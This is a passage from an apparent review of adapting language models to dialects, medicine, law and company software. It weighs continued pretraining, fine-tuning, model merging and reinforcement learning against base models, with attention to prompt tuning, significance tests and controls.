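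Even Qwen's improvement is hard to credit to the dialect text. Its dialect score fell to 50.3 after continued pretraining and rose only after the instruction training. It also ended up scoring higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, which suggests that something other than dialect understanding affected the scores. Painter and colleagues were also not mainly targeting African American English. On a sentiment test in Australian, Indian and British English, Qwen rose from 86.1 to 90.2, while Llama and Gemma each lost between two and three points.

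Fine-tuning changed the models' writing more reliably than their comprehension. Painter and colleagues trained Llama on answers they had rewritten by rule into a particular dialect. When ties are excluded, human judges found its output more dialectal than that of an ordinary instruction-tuned version 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Each variety had just two judges, who assessed how dialectal the answers were, not how good they were.

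*DialectLLM* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from fine-tuning. Training Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B on generated dialogues in several dialects raised accuracy on the paper's benchmark from 30% to about 90%, above leading general models. The training and test dialogues shared no seed words, which rules out simple memorisation. But they came from the same generation process, so the fine-tuned models may have learned how that process renders dialect, while the general models were not trained on its output.

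### French and German dialects

Québec French offers a more natural test because benchmarks test the same skills in both Québec and standard French. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) used low-rank updates to continue pretraining on 86 million tokens of Québec text, and concluded that a collection this small can be enough to adapt a model. However, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) compared different mixtures of training text under the same limited budget, and advises against treating continued pretraining as the default remedy when dialect text is scarce.

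More text in the standard variety does not seem to be a substitute for text in the dialect. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested eight models adapted to French on Québec idioms. None was among the best performers, and four scored below random guessing on at least one test. Most had been trained on text collected in France or machine-translated from English.

Smaller dialects lack even a basic comparison of models with and without fine-tuning. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested leading models on defining words from the dialect of Mainz, in Germany, and on supplying the dialect word for a given definition. They did badly at both. Adding worked examples and automatically extracted rules to the prompt helped a little, but the study did not try fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether that would help more.

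## Medical language models in English and German

Medicine was an early success for continued pretraining. In 2019, researchers trained BERT further on biomedical papers to make BioBERT and on hospital notes to make ClinicalBERT. Jeong, Mani and colleagues recount in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) that these encoders outperformed general ones after fine-tuning. The tasks included extracting medical concepts from patient reports, linking genes to diseases in research abstracts, and judging whether one statement about a patient follows from another.

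Developers have since applied the same method to large language models, and they usually release a medical version after each stronger general model. Jeong and colleagues found that most of the English medical models they tested were no better than their base models. Doll and colleagues, working in German, raised the exam scores of two small models by about six points.

### Ten medical models and their base models

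In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested seven medical language models on exam-style questions in English. Their 2025 extension added three models, questions about clinical notes, and a comparison after fine-tuning. The ten models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and are based on Mistral 7B or on Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3.

The developers adapted these models in different ways. They trained BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM on papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, and Meditron on PubMed papers and clinical guidelines. They trained the three Med42 models largely on medical questions with answers, and Clinical-Camel on a mix of papers, chatbot conversations and exam questions. The developers of the two OpenBioLLM models have not disclosed their training data. The study therefore tests the medical models that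 people could download and does not isolate the effect of continued pretraining.

The paper counts 22 text datasets but lists only 21. Thirteen cover medical knowledge, mostly with questions from licensing exams and university courses. The other eight use clinical notes: Romanov and Shivade's inference dataset, two on the meaning of abbreviations in context, one with questions about discharge summaries, and four on whether a patient has asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity.

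A model's score can depend on small details of the prompt, and the best prompt for one model is often not the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore tuned the prompt separately for every model on every dataset. They generated ten random formats, added one written by hand, and drew ten sets of three worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations on separate validation questions and used the best for the test. When a medical model's developers had recommended a format, Jeong and colleagues kept it and varied only the examples.

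They also used the bootstrap to test whether each difference could be due to chance. From a test set of n questions, they drew n questions at random, allowing repeats, and computed the difference in accuracy between the two models. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the differences. They counted a win for the medical model if the whole range was above zero, a loss if it was all below zero, and a tie otherwise.

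Suppose that, of 135 anatomy questions, only the medical model answers 15 correctly and only the base model answers another 10 correctly. The medical model leads by 3.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 11. Because it includes zero, the result counts as a tie.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the medical models won, tied and lost.

| Questions | Setting | Won | Tied | Lost |
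|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples in the prompt | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes | No examples in the prompt | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

Without fine-tuning, the medical models lost more often than they won in every setting. Only BioMistral came out ahead on medical knowledge both with and without examples, and its scores were fairly low. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, so a few results are probably due to chance. If no pair of models truly differed, about 2 of the 89 comparisons on medical knowledge would still count as wins, compared with the eight that the medical models won without examples.

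The medical models' 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes comes from only 30 comparisons, of which they lost 17, won 8 and tied 5. Full-length notes left no room in the prompt for three examples, so the researchers used only the three datasets with short excerpts. Two of those test the same narrow skill, working out abbreviations.

Some models also lost because they answered in the wrong form, since naming several options or none counted as wrong. BioMedGPT-LM lost all eight comparisons on clinical notes without examples, partly because it often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When the researchers made it choose among the answer letters, it won four of the eight. In the medical knowledge tests with three examples, applying this restriction to every model cut losses from 38.2% to 14.6%, while wins stayed at about 11%. On clinical notes, losses fell to 43.3% and wins rose to 33.3%.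 The study therefore gives stronger evidence that adaptation rarely helped than that it did harm.

A similar problem inflates some of the wins. Two models, Clinical-Camel and the older Med42, account for 13 of the 21 wins on clinical notes without examples in the prompt. On the four datasets with full-length notes, they often beat their base model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, by 20 points or more. The base model had not been trained to follow instructions, while the two medical models had trained on questions and conversations, so they may just have learned to answer when asked. When the prompt included three examples to show the base model what an answer looks like, Clinical-Camel tied one comparison and lost two.

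### Results after fine-tuning

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on each dataset's training questions with low-rank updates. On medical knowledge, the medical models now won just over half the comparisons and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. Meditron and BioMedGPT-LM, which are based on Llama 2, each won three of four comparisons. OpenBioLLM is based on the newer Llama 3. Its larger version won two of four, and its smaller version won one.

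On clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons were ties. All the models did well after fine-tuning, so a medical model could do little better than the others. Similarly, adaptation added almost nothing to the RoBERTa models once there were enough labelled sentences.

It may also matter that at least four of the ten medical models learned mainly from research papers, which are very different from doctors' abbreviated notes. In Romanov and Shivade's earlier experiment, word vectors trained on hospital notes helped much more than vectors trained on abstracts.

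All these tests had fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended work such as writing discharge instructions. The models are also old. MedGemma, a newer one, did beat its base model on licensing-exam questions in Buskila's experiment.

### How one prompt for both models exaggerated the gains

Most of these medical models were released with reports of better performance. To see why, Jeong and colleagues repeated their analysis with looser methods. They tuned the prompt for the medical model only, gave the same prompt to the base model, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. Without examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on medical knowledge and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

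Dropping the significance test turns nearly every tie into a win or a loss, so it can exaggerate both, whereas tuning the prompt for only one model favors that model. With the significance test in place and three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel won none of its 11 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost four when each model used its own preferred prompt. When both models used Clinical-Camel's prompt, it won six and lost none. For one set of questions, the main difference between the two preferred prompts was that one put the word "Question" between asterisks and the other put it after three hash signs.

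Developers can make this mistake without noticing when they try out prompts on their new model and then run the base model for comparison. Of the seven original publications behind the ten models, four compared the medical model with its base model, two partly accounted for the choice of prompt, and none tested for statistical significance.

Separate tuning relied on up to 500 labelled validation questions per dataset. A hospital without labelled questions would have to guess which prompt to use. Jeong and colleagues did not test that situation, and their shared prompt does not represent it, because they had tuned it for the medical model.

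### When the model can read the evidence

A medical model may have more knowledge than a general one but no advantage when both are given the relevant facts. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared MedGemma with Gemma, both with 27 billion parameters, on writing the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies.

In one condition, the model was given only the title. It broke the topic into smaller questions, answered them from memory and drafted a conclusion. In another, it was given the abstracts of all the studies in the meta-analysis, typically about 11. A more realistic version used a search system to retrieve five abstracts for each smaller question from a collection of 25,000. Three general models graded the conclusions against the published ones on a scale from 0 to 5.

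| Model | From memory | With retrieved abstracts | With all source abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 1.77 | 2.37 | 2.58 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | 2.17 | 2.68 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 2.27 | 2.53 | 2.72 |

MedGemma outscored Gemma by 0.40 when the models answered without sources (p = 0.004) and by 0.14 when they were given all the source abstracts (p = 0.054). Ha and colleagues conclude that source documents largely cancel the benefit of medical training. The gap did shrink, but the second p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and they did not test whether the two gaps differ from each other. With retrieved abstracts, as in ordinary use, MedGemma still led by 0.31, though they did not test that difference for significance.

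Nine people with training in pharmacy, biology or health science also graded 20 of the conclusions. They scored MedGemma higher by similar margins, 0.43 without the abstracts and 0.15 with them, but neither difference was statistically significant with so few items.

The evidence is clearer that the documents mattered more than the medical training. Giving Gemma the abstracts raised its score by 0.81, twice MedGemma's lead over it when both answered from memory. Qwen3, a general model less than a third of MedGemma's size, matched it with the abstracts and scored slightly higher without them. The test somewhat favoured the abstracts, because Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions another model had classified as inferable from the abstracts. That may be why the documents helped so much here and so little in Buskila's experiment, where the retrieved passages were explanations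 for other exam questions.

Medical training also did not stop MedGemma from relying on false evidence. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, MedGemma scored 1.00 and Gemma 0.98, because both wrote coherent conclusions from the false claims.

### Continued pretraining on German medical text

German hospitals often have to keep patient records on local computers, and the small general models that can run there tend to be weaker in German medicine. No large collection of German medical text existed for training, so Doll and colleagues built one from the German part of FineWeb2, which has about 428 million documents.

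Having a large language model read every document would have been expensive, so the researchers asked one to label about 260,000, accepting only medical text that looked scientific, accurate and well structured. They trained a much smaller classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole collection. They set the classifier to be strict, so about 95% of the documents it accepted matched the larger model's "medical" label, but it missed about a fifth of the medical ones. This left 7.3 million documents, with 5.1 billion words.

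Three people checked 100 of the larger model's filtering decisions and mostly agreed with them, but the model wrongly classified a web page on the health benefits of tiger nuts as medical.

Doll and colleagues trained three models on this collection, going through it twice. They tested the models on German versions of three sets of medical questions (anatomy, clinical knowledge and college medicine) and on 500 questions from a US licensing exam, with one worked example in the prompt. The scores are average accuracies in per cent.

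| Model | Unadapted | Continued pretraining | Then merged with the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Doll and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.5 to 1.7 points for each average but do not test the differences. If we treat the scores as independent, continued pretraining improved the two small models by about 2.5 standard errors or more, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 24-billion-parameter model improved by only 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be noise. Independence is probably a cautious assumption, because each pair of models answered the same questions.

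Some of the improvement did not depend on medical text. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 on the same amount of random German web text, of which less than 1% was medical. Its score rose by 2.6 points, from 59.1 to 61.7, compared with 5.8 points after training on medical text. After merging, the gains were 3.9 points with random text and 6.2 with medical text. On the licensing exam, the model trained on random text scored slightly higher than the one trained on medical text, 53.2% against 52.6%.

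Roughly half of the benefit seems to have come from more training in German. The medical text added another two or three points, mostly on the anatomy questions. This control covers only one model and one run, but it is useful because the usual comparison with the base model cannot separate gains from learning the language from gains from learning the subject.

### What merging repaired and what it damaged

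To restore the models' ability to follow instructions, Doll and colleagues merged each adapted model with its unadapted version by spherical linear interpolation. If a and b are corresponding sets of weights from the two models and θ is the angle between them, the merged weights are:

[sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · b

The formula gives the unadapted model at t = 0 and the adapted one at t = 1. Between them it follows an arc, whereas an ordinary average follows a straight line. If a and b both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, their ordinary average has length 0.87, while their spherical average has length 1. When two models are closely related, the angle is likely to be small and the two averages nearly the same.

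The researchers varied t across the network. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, t went from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, though not steadily. In the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, it went from 1 to 0. Everywhere else it was 0.5. They took these settings from earlier work and used them for every model.

Merging changed the medical exam scores by only 0.1 to 1.4 points on average. Its effect was clearer in the group's later experiments, described below. On German versions of school mathematics problems, continued pretraining lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 71.2% to 57.9%, and merging raised it to 72.2%.

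The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two models' answers to open medical questions. It chose the merged Qwen2.5's answers over the unadapted version's in 66% of comparisons. Adaptation and merging also raised Qwen2.5's share of wins against the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model from 9% to 31%. The merged 24-billion-parameter model scored three points higher on the exams than its unadapted version, but GPT-4.1-mini chose the unadapted version's answers more often. Doll and colleagues think the merging settings may not have suited a model of that size.

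GPT-4.1 then checked 216 answers per model for specific faults and found fewer contradictions and less overconfidence in the merged small models. But their answers were wordier, probably because the training documents were wordy. The merged Mistral model with 7 billion parameters also switched languages without reason in 207 answers, up from 12. Qwen2.5 showed no such change, and Doll and colleagues do not explain why only one model was affected.

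GPT-4.1-mini nevertheless rated the merged Mistral's answers above the unadapted version's. Either it barely penalised answers that mixed languages, or GPT-4.1 was counting trivial cases of mixing, such as an English technical term. No doctors took part, and a German doctor might have judged those answers differently.

### Sounding expert before knowing more

The same group studied adaptation more closely in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (November 2026), a different paper from the dialect study with the same main title. They adapted eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to the German medical collection. During one pass through its 9.5 billion tokens, they saved 18 copies of each model and merged each copy with the unadapted version.

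They measured exam accuracy, and they had GPT-5-mini compare each copy's answers to open questions with those of the unadapted model. They then fitted a curve to each measure:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ the starting score, A the level at which the score settles, and τ a measure of how slowly it settles. The model reaches 90% of its total gain after about 2.3τ tokens. The researchers left out curves whose rise barely exceeded the noise.

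| Measure | Median tokens to reach 90% of the gain | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
| Judged preference | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Change in word choice | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Exam accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

Preference settled before exam accuracy in five of the six models with usable curves for both. The p-value was 0.06, but with six models it could have fallen below 0.05 only if all six had agreed. The median difference was 1.5 billion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 3.9 billion. This order is therefore plausible, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

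One reason to expect this order is that medical vocabulary, a sober tone and lists of causes and treatments occur in a large share of medical documents, while a particular fact, such as which drug is unsafe with another, may occur in only a few. After 1.7 billion of the 9.5 billion tokens, a model has trained on less than a fifth of the collection. If 20 documents mention the fact, the model has seen about four of them, but it has already seen more than a million examples of medical style.

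The researchers' other measurements fit this account. They had GPT-5-mini rate the answers for several qualities, and in the Qwen2.5 models, helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early while factual accuracy kept rising. The mix of words in the answers, which they measured without a judge, also settled early.

They also used HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which graders check answers against points that doctors listed. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their unadapted versions, the same two that had the clearest gains in exam accuracy. Most of the 180 conversations were machine translations, so these results are supporting evidence at best.

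A developer who stops training when a judge's preference levels off could therefore end up with a model whose answers sound like a doctor's but are not much more accurate than before. This is worse than no adaptation if the style leads people to trust wrong answers.

### Why the German models gained more

The English and German results are less contradictory than they look, because neither German study used clinical notes and only the questions on medical knowledge can be compared. On those questions, the English medical models mostly tied with or lost to their base models, while the two German models with 7 billion parameters gained about six points.

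The most convincing explanation is that the general models had already been trained on more medical text in English than in German. Training collections for general models often include PubMed, so further training on English medical text may repeat papers that the base model was trained on. German medical text makes up a much smaller part of such collections, and the experiment with random web text suggests that the Qwen model had been trained on too little German of any kind. Other results are consistent with this explanation. Touchent and de la Clergerie got larger gains in French than in English when they changed the training objective, and the cardiology encoders benefited mostly in languages whose base models had been trained on little biomedical text. Within German, the newer Qwen3 models improved less than the Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because they started with more knowledge.

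The quality of the training text may also have affected the results. Doll and colleagues selected documents for accuracy and clear structure, and web pages that explain medicine may resemble exam questions more than research papers do. However, BioMistral learned only from PubMed papers and was the most consistent winner among the English models. The obvious test would be to train the same model on English and German medical collections filtered in the same way, but nobody has done this.

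Model size can't explain the contrast, because models of the same size differ in this way. BioMedGPT-LM and the smaller Meditron also have 7 billion parameters, and they lost far more often than they won. Adaptation may still add less to larger models, since the German model with 24 billion parameters gained little. But that model also had the highest score before adaptation, and a study that adapted models to Portuguese found that specialisation helped larger models more.

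Some of the difference probably comes from how the models were tested. Tuning prompts for each model was enough to reverse some of the English results, and Doll and colleagues did not report doing this. But they used a standard format rather than one chosen to suit the adapted models, so there is no particular reason to think it favoured them. A gain of six points might shrink under Jeong and colleagues' procedure but would probably not disappear.

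### Adaptation by reinforcement learning

The German studies relied on continued pretraining and model merging. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (October 2026) tried to adapt models to medicine by reinforcement learning alone. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

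This works poorly when a model is too weak to produce any good answers, because it then has nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore added one answer per question from another model, the teacher. But the usual method multiplies each token's effect on training by the probability the model already gives that token, so a token with a probability of 1% has a hundredth of the effect it would have in ordinary fine-tuning. The model then learns almost nothing from the most unfamiliar parts of the teacher's answer, where it has the most to learn. The researchers corrected this for tokens with a probability below 10%.

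They also kept a teacher's answer only if it scored higher than all the model's own attempts. Without that rule, a test model's score on HealthBench fell from 65.4 to 52.7, close to the teacher's own 51.9. "Reinforcement learning alone" is not quite accurate, since the model imitates a teacher for a while, but the training skips the separate stage of fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

The final models were trained on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions and 40,000 open-ended tasks, of which 10,000 came from outside medicine. The table compares them with the Qwen models they started from and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. HealthBench Professional covers tasks that clinicians face at work, and the other three tests are multiple-choice.

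| Model | HealthBench Professional | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 31.9 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 28.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-3, 9 billion | 68.3 | 84.4 | 85.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 33.3 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 40.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-3, 27 billion | 71.4 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 48.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 64.4 |

The larger HuatuoGPT-3 gained 38 points over its starting model on HealthBench Professional, more than doubling the score and passing GPT-6 Astra. However, its training on open-ended answers used the same kind of scoring as HealthBench, with a model checking each answer against a list of points. Part of the gain may come from learning what such a grader rewards, such as covering every possible point. GPT-6 Astra was still 16 points ahead on MedXpertQA, where answering this way can't help.

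The multiple-choice gains are smaller, between 2.7 and 7.3 points for the larger model, but more informative, because they show that recent models already trained on plenty of English medical text can still improve. The questions in their earlier training may have given these models knowledge that they used poorly, and practice with rewards could have taught them to use it better without adding many new facts. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

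They did compare training methods on a smaller model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, using 20,000 examples.

| Training | HealthBench | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 59.8 | 48.1 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher answers, then reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 63.5 | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a temporary teacher | 67.2 | 65.2 | 25.9 |

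All three started from a version of Qwen3 that had not been trained to follow instructions and scored only 22.1 on HealthBench. The ordinary chat version is a fairer baseline, since it scored 45.9 on HealthBench, 56.6 on Medbullets and 18.8 on MedXpertQA. The temporary-teacher method improved on those scores by 21.3, 8.6 and 7.1 points, respectively.

The mixture of rewards is also relevant to the German group's warning about models that sound expert too early. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* recommends that developers who use a judge's scores as rewards combine them with checks of factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues did roughly that by training on exam questions and open-ended tasks together, and the combination did better on open-ended tasks than training on those tasks alone. They did not compare their method with continued pretraining, and none of their main tests used real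 hospital notes.

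## Legal and company documents

Lawyers and companies use ordinary words in special senses. Much of their writing, including contracts and technical support records, rarely reaches the public web, so general models have probably learned little from it. The first attempts to adapt models to legal text achieved very little, even though adaptation ought to help with legal and company writing.

### Legal pretraining and the CaseHOLD test

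By 2021, several teams had trained BERT or RoBERTa on legal text. One improved F1 on contracts by 0.4 to 0.7 points, and another raised accuracy on bar exam questions from 32.8% to 36.1%. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) suspected that the gains were small because existing legal tasks were either too easy or too unlike the pretraining text.

CaseHOLD is a harder test, built from US court decisions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add its holding, the legal rule that the court applied to the facts. Each of the 53,137 questions in CaseHOLD is a passage of this kind with the holding removed, and the model has to pick the missing holding out of five options. The four wrong options are real holdings with similar wording. A law student scored 94% on a pilot version.

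Zheng and colleagues collected 3.4 million decisions, used a tenth of them to create the questions and trained on the rest. For Legal-BERT, they trained BERT for another million steps on the decisions. They trained Custom Legal-BERT on the decisions from scratch for two million steps, with a vocabulary built from legal text. As a control, they trained BERT for another million steps on Wikipedia, so that all three models had two million steps in total.

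The models were tested on CaseHOLD and two older tasks: spotting sentences that overrule an earlier decision, and spotting potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. The scores are F1 scores.

| Task | BERT | BERT, trained twice as long | Legal-BERT | Custom Legal-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.4 |
| Terms of service | 72.2 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| CaseHOLD | 61.3 | 62.3 | 68.0 | 69.5 |

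On terms of service, Legal-BERT beat the original BERT by 2.8 points but lost by 2.3 to the control, the longer-trained BERT, so more training on Wikipedia helped more than training on court decisions. Without the control, the benefit of longer training would have looked like a benefit of legal text. On CaseHOLD, Legal-BERT beat the control by 5.7 points and Custom Legal-BERT beat it by 7.2. The custom model's extra gain could come from its vocabulary or from its additional million steps on legal text.

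The overruling task left little room for improvement. Judges tend to use words like "overrule" and "disapprove" when they overrule a decision, and even a small network without pretraining scored 91.0.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how specific each task was to law. Before fine-tuning, they subtracted Legal-BERT's loss on the task from BERT's, so a positive number means that legal pretraining already helps. The difference was −0.085 for terms of service, −0.028 for overruling and 0.084 for CaseHOLD. Legal-BERT's gains over the control rank the tasks in the same order, but three tasks would match by chance one time in six. When the researchers gave more weight to the most law-specific questions within CaseHOLD, the gain rose by only 0.8 points. The measure also requires a model already trained on legal text, which limits its use for deciding whether to train one.

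Legal-BERT's advantage was largest when labeled data was scarce. It led the control by 17.6 points with a single training question and by about six points with the full training set. RoBERTa showed the same pattern on clinical trial abstracts.

Part of Legal-BERT's gain on CaseHOLD may come from memorized holdings rather than a better grasp of legal language. The questions use decisions that the model had not trained on, but other decisions cite the same earlier cases, so it may have learned which holding goes with which case name. That knowledge is still useful for legal research.

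### Training questions written from German statutes

Labeled legal data is often scarce because lawyers are expensive annotators. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had a language model, rather than lawyers, write questions and answers from Germany's constitution and its civil, criminal and social codes. They asked for four levels of difficulty.

Under section 857 of the civil code, for example, possession passes to the heir. At level 1, the question is simply what happens to a dead person's possession. At level 2, a client who doesn't know the statute asks whether he must wait for a court before he can get to his late brother's belongings. Level 3 involves a dispute in which a tenant dies and an acquaintance takes valuables from the locked flat, then argues that the absent heir does not possess them yet. Level 4 questions require two or more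 sections of the law. Every answer had to cite the relevant section and rely only on the text supplied.

A reviewing model then compared each pair with the statute and discarded those that were unanswerable, unsupported or repetitive. This cut the set from 31,777 pairs to 23,905, of which only 441 were at level 4. For comparison, the researchers generated a simpler set by asking GPT-4 to turn each passage into questions in one step, with no levels and no review.

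They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on each set with low-rank updates, which took nine or ten hours on one GPU. Half of the tests covered sections of the civil code held out of the training data. The other half used legal documents from the web, such as court decisions, which the model received along with the question. GPT-4.1 graded the open answers. All scores are percentages.

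| Model | Training questions | Civil code, open | Civil code, multiple choice | Web documents, open | Web documents, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 39.2 | 64.0 | 43.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | One-step | 37.6 | 64.2 | 35.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Graded | 59.2 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 | None | 36.8 | 67.0 | 38.7 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 3 | One-step | 46.6 | 67.1 | 41.8 | 66.9 |
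| Gemma 3 | Graded | 76.4 | 75.1 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 | None | 74.7 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 72.0 |

The graded questions improved every score. The one-step questions hardly changed multiple-choice scores and lowered Llama's score on open questions about web documents by 7.6 points. So the way developers generate training questions matters a lot, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the difficulty levels from that of the review, because the one-step set had neither.

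Gemma gained 39.6 points on open questions about the civil code but only 8.1 on multiple-choice questions about the same code. The training pairs did not cover the tested sections, so Gemma cannot have learned the answers from them directly. It may have learned the form of a good answer, such as citing a section and stating the conditions that apply. If so, the multiple-choice gain better reflects how much its legal knowledge or reasoning improved.

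The adapted Gemma scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on open questions about the civil code, with a lead of about 12 of 715 questions. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, but it still scored higher on the other three tests, by almost 23 points on open questions about web documents.

The models trained on graded questions roughly kept their general abilities, which fine-tuning can damage. Their scores on four tests of science and general knowledge, one of them in German, changed by between −1.7 and +2.9 points.

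In the tests on web documents, the model was given the relevant passage, as it would be after a successful search, and adaptation still added 12.4 points for Llama and 15.8 for Gemma on open questions. Adaptation can evidently help a model use the text in its prompt. Bashir and colleagues leave testing with a real search system to future work.

### Model size and Portuguese exams

In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web pages, and found that specialisation saved more compute as the models grew. They had expected specialisation to matter less to larger models, which have more room for both general and specialised knowledge.

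The full collection had about 58 billion tokens. Classifiers selected 8.4 billion tokens each of legal, medical and accounting text. All models trained on the same total number of tokens, so they made either one pass over the full collection or seven over a specialised one. The tests were recent Brazilian professional exams, including 478 bar exam questions.

The researchers measured perplexity on the exam questions, defined as 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the letter of the correct answer. A model that is certain of the correct letter scores 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 4. They averaged the scores over all questions and recorded how much training each model needed to reach its lowest average.

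At every size, the specialised models reached a lower perplexity in their own subject than the general models did. In law, the general model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach its lowest perplexity as the specialised model needed to match it. At 14 billion parameters, the general model needed 4.3 times as many.

The ratio grew because the larger specialised models peaked sooner. The smallest peaked after 33.6 billion tokens, or four passes over the legal text, and the largest after 12.6 billion, or one and a half passes, perhaps because a large model learns what it can from a limited collection more quickly. Multiplying these token counts by the ratios shows that the general model needed about 54 billion tokens at both sizes. That was close to the end of its training, so it might have improved further in a longer run.

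The quality advantage in law did not clearly grow with model size. It did seem to grow in medicine and accounting, but the filtering there was much looser because the web pages contained so little relevant text. The accounting collection included pages that scored as low as 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. The largest model still used about 3.5 times as much compute as the smallest to reach its best result, given that training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

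Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model answers correctly. If the probability of the right letter rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong letter stays at 60%, perplexity falls from 20 to 5 but the answer is still wrong. The average depends heavily on the worst questions, since one question where the right letter has a 1% probability contributes as much as 50 questions where it has 50%. Multiple-choice exams don't test whether a model can draft a contract or find the relevant precedent. The study also did not compare specialisation with retrieval.

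*Juru* (2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, does report accuracy, for Sabiá-2 Small, a Portuguese model that the team trained further on Brazilian legal text. The model's accuracy on law exams peaked at 72.0% after 3.78 billion tokens, while its accuracy on general exams was highest, at 68.8%, before the legal training began. The 2025 study found less forgetting of general knowledge in larger specialised models, which it attributes to their shorter training. Accuracy in law and the amount of forgetting therefore both depend on when training stops, and a developer needs both law and general exam questions to choose that point.

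### One company's software manuals

A company usually has far less text than a legal system. Hitachi's JP1 software, which schedules and monitors tasks on business computer systems, has its own vocabulary. A "job" in JP1 is the smallest unit of an automated process, and a "wait condition" controls the order in which units run.

In *Agent Fine-tuning through Distillation for Domain-specific LLMs in Microdomains*, Xue, Tsunokake and colleagues (2025) adapted a 70-billion-parameter Japanese version of Llama 3.1 to JP1 and let it search the manuals. It scored 14 percentage points higher than its base model on certification exam questions. The test had only 42 different questions, each asked with its answer options in all 24 possible orders, so the gain corresponds to about six questions. GPT-4 condensed the search results during the test, so the system did not rely on the adapted model alone.

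Support engineers have to write answers rather than choose them from a list. Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026), in *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, therefore tested with ten real customer questions that the service desk had found too hard and passed on to experts.

They continued pretraining the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 193 JP1 documents containing 18.3 million tokens. The smallest collection in the RoBERTa experiments was over 100 times larger. They mixed in about nine times as much general Japanese text, by file size, and then fine-tuned the model on 12,305 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote from the manuals.

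The evaluation treats answering as three steps: recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion, and writing the answer. To find out where a model fails, the researchers gave it the correct result of a step in the prompt and checked whether its final answers improved. They used three versions of each question:

- The question alone, so that the model had to do all three steps.
- The question with the relevant passages from the manuals, which left reasoning and writing.
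- The question with the correct conclusions, which left only the writing.

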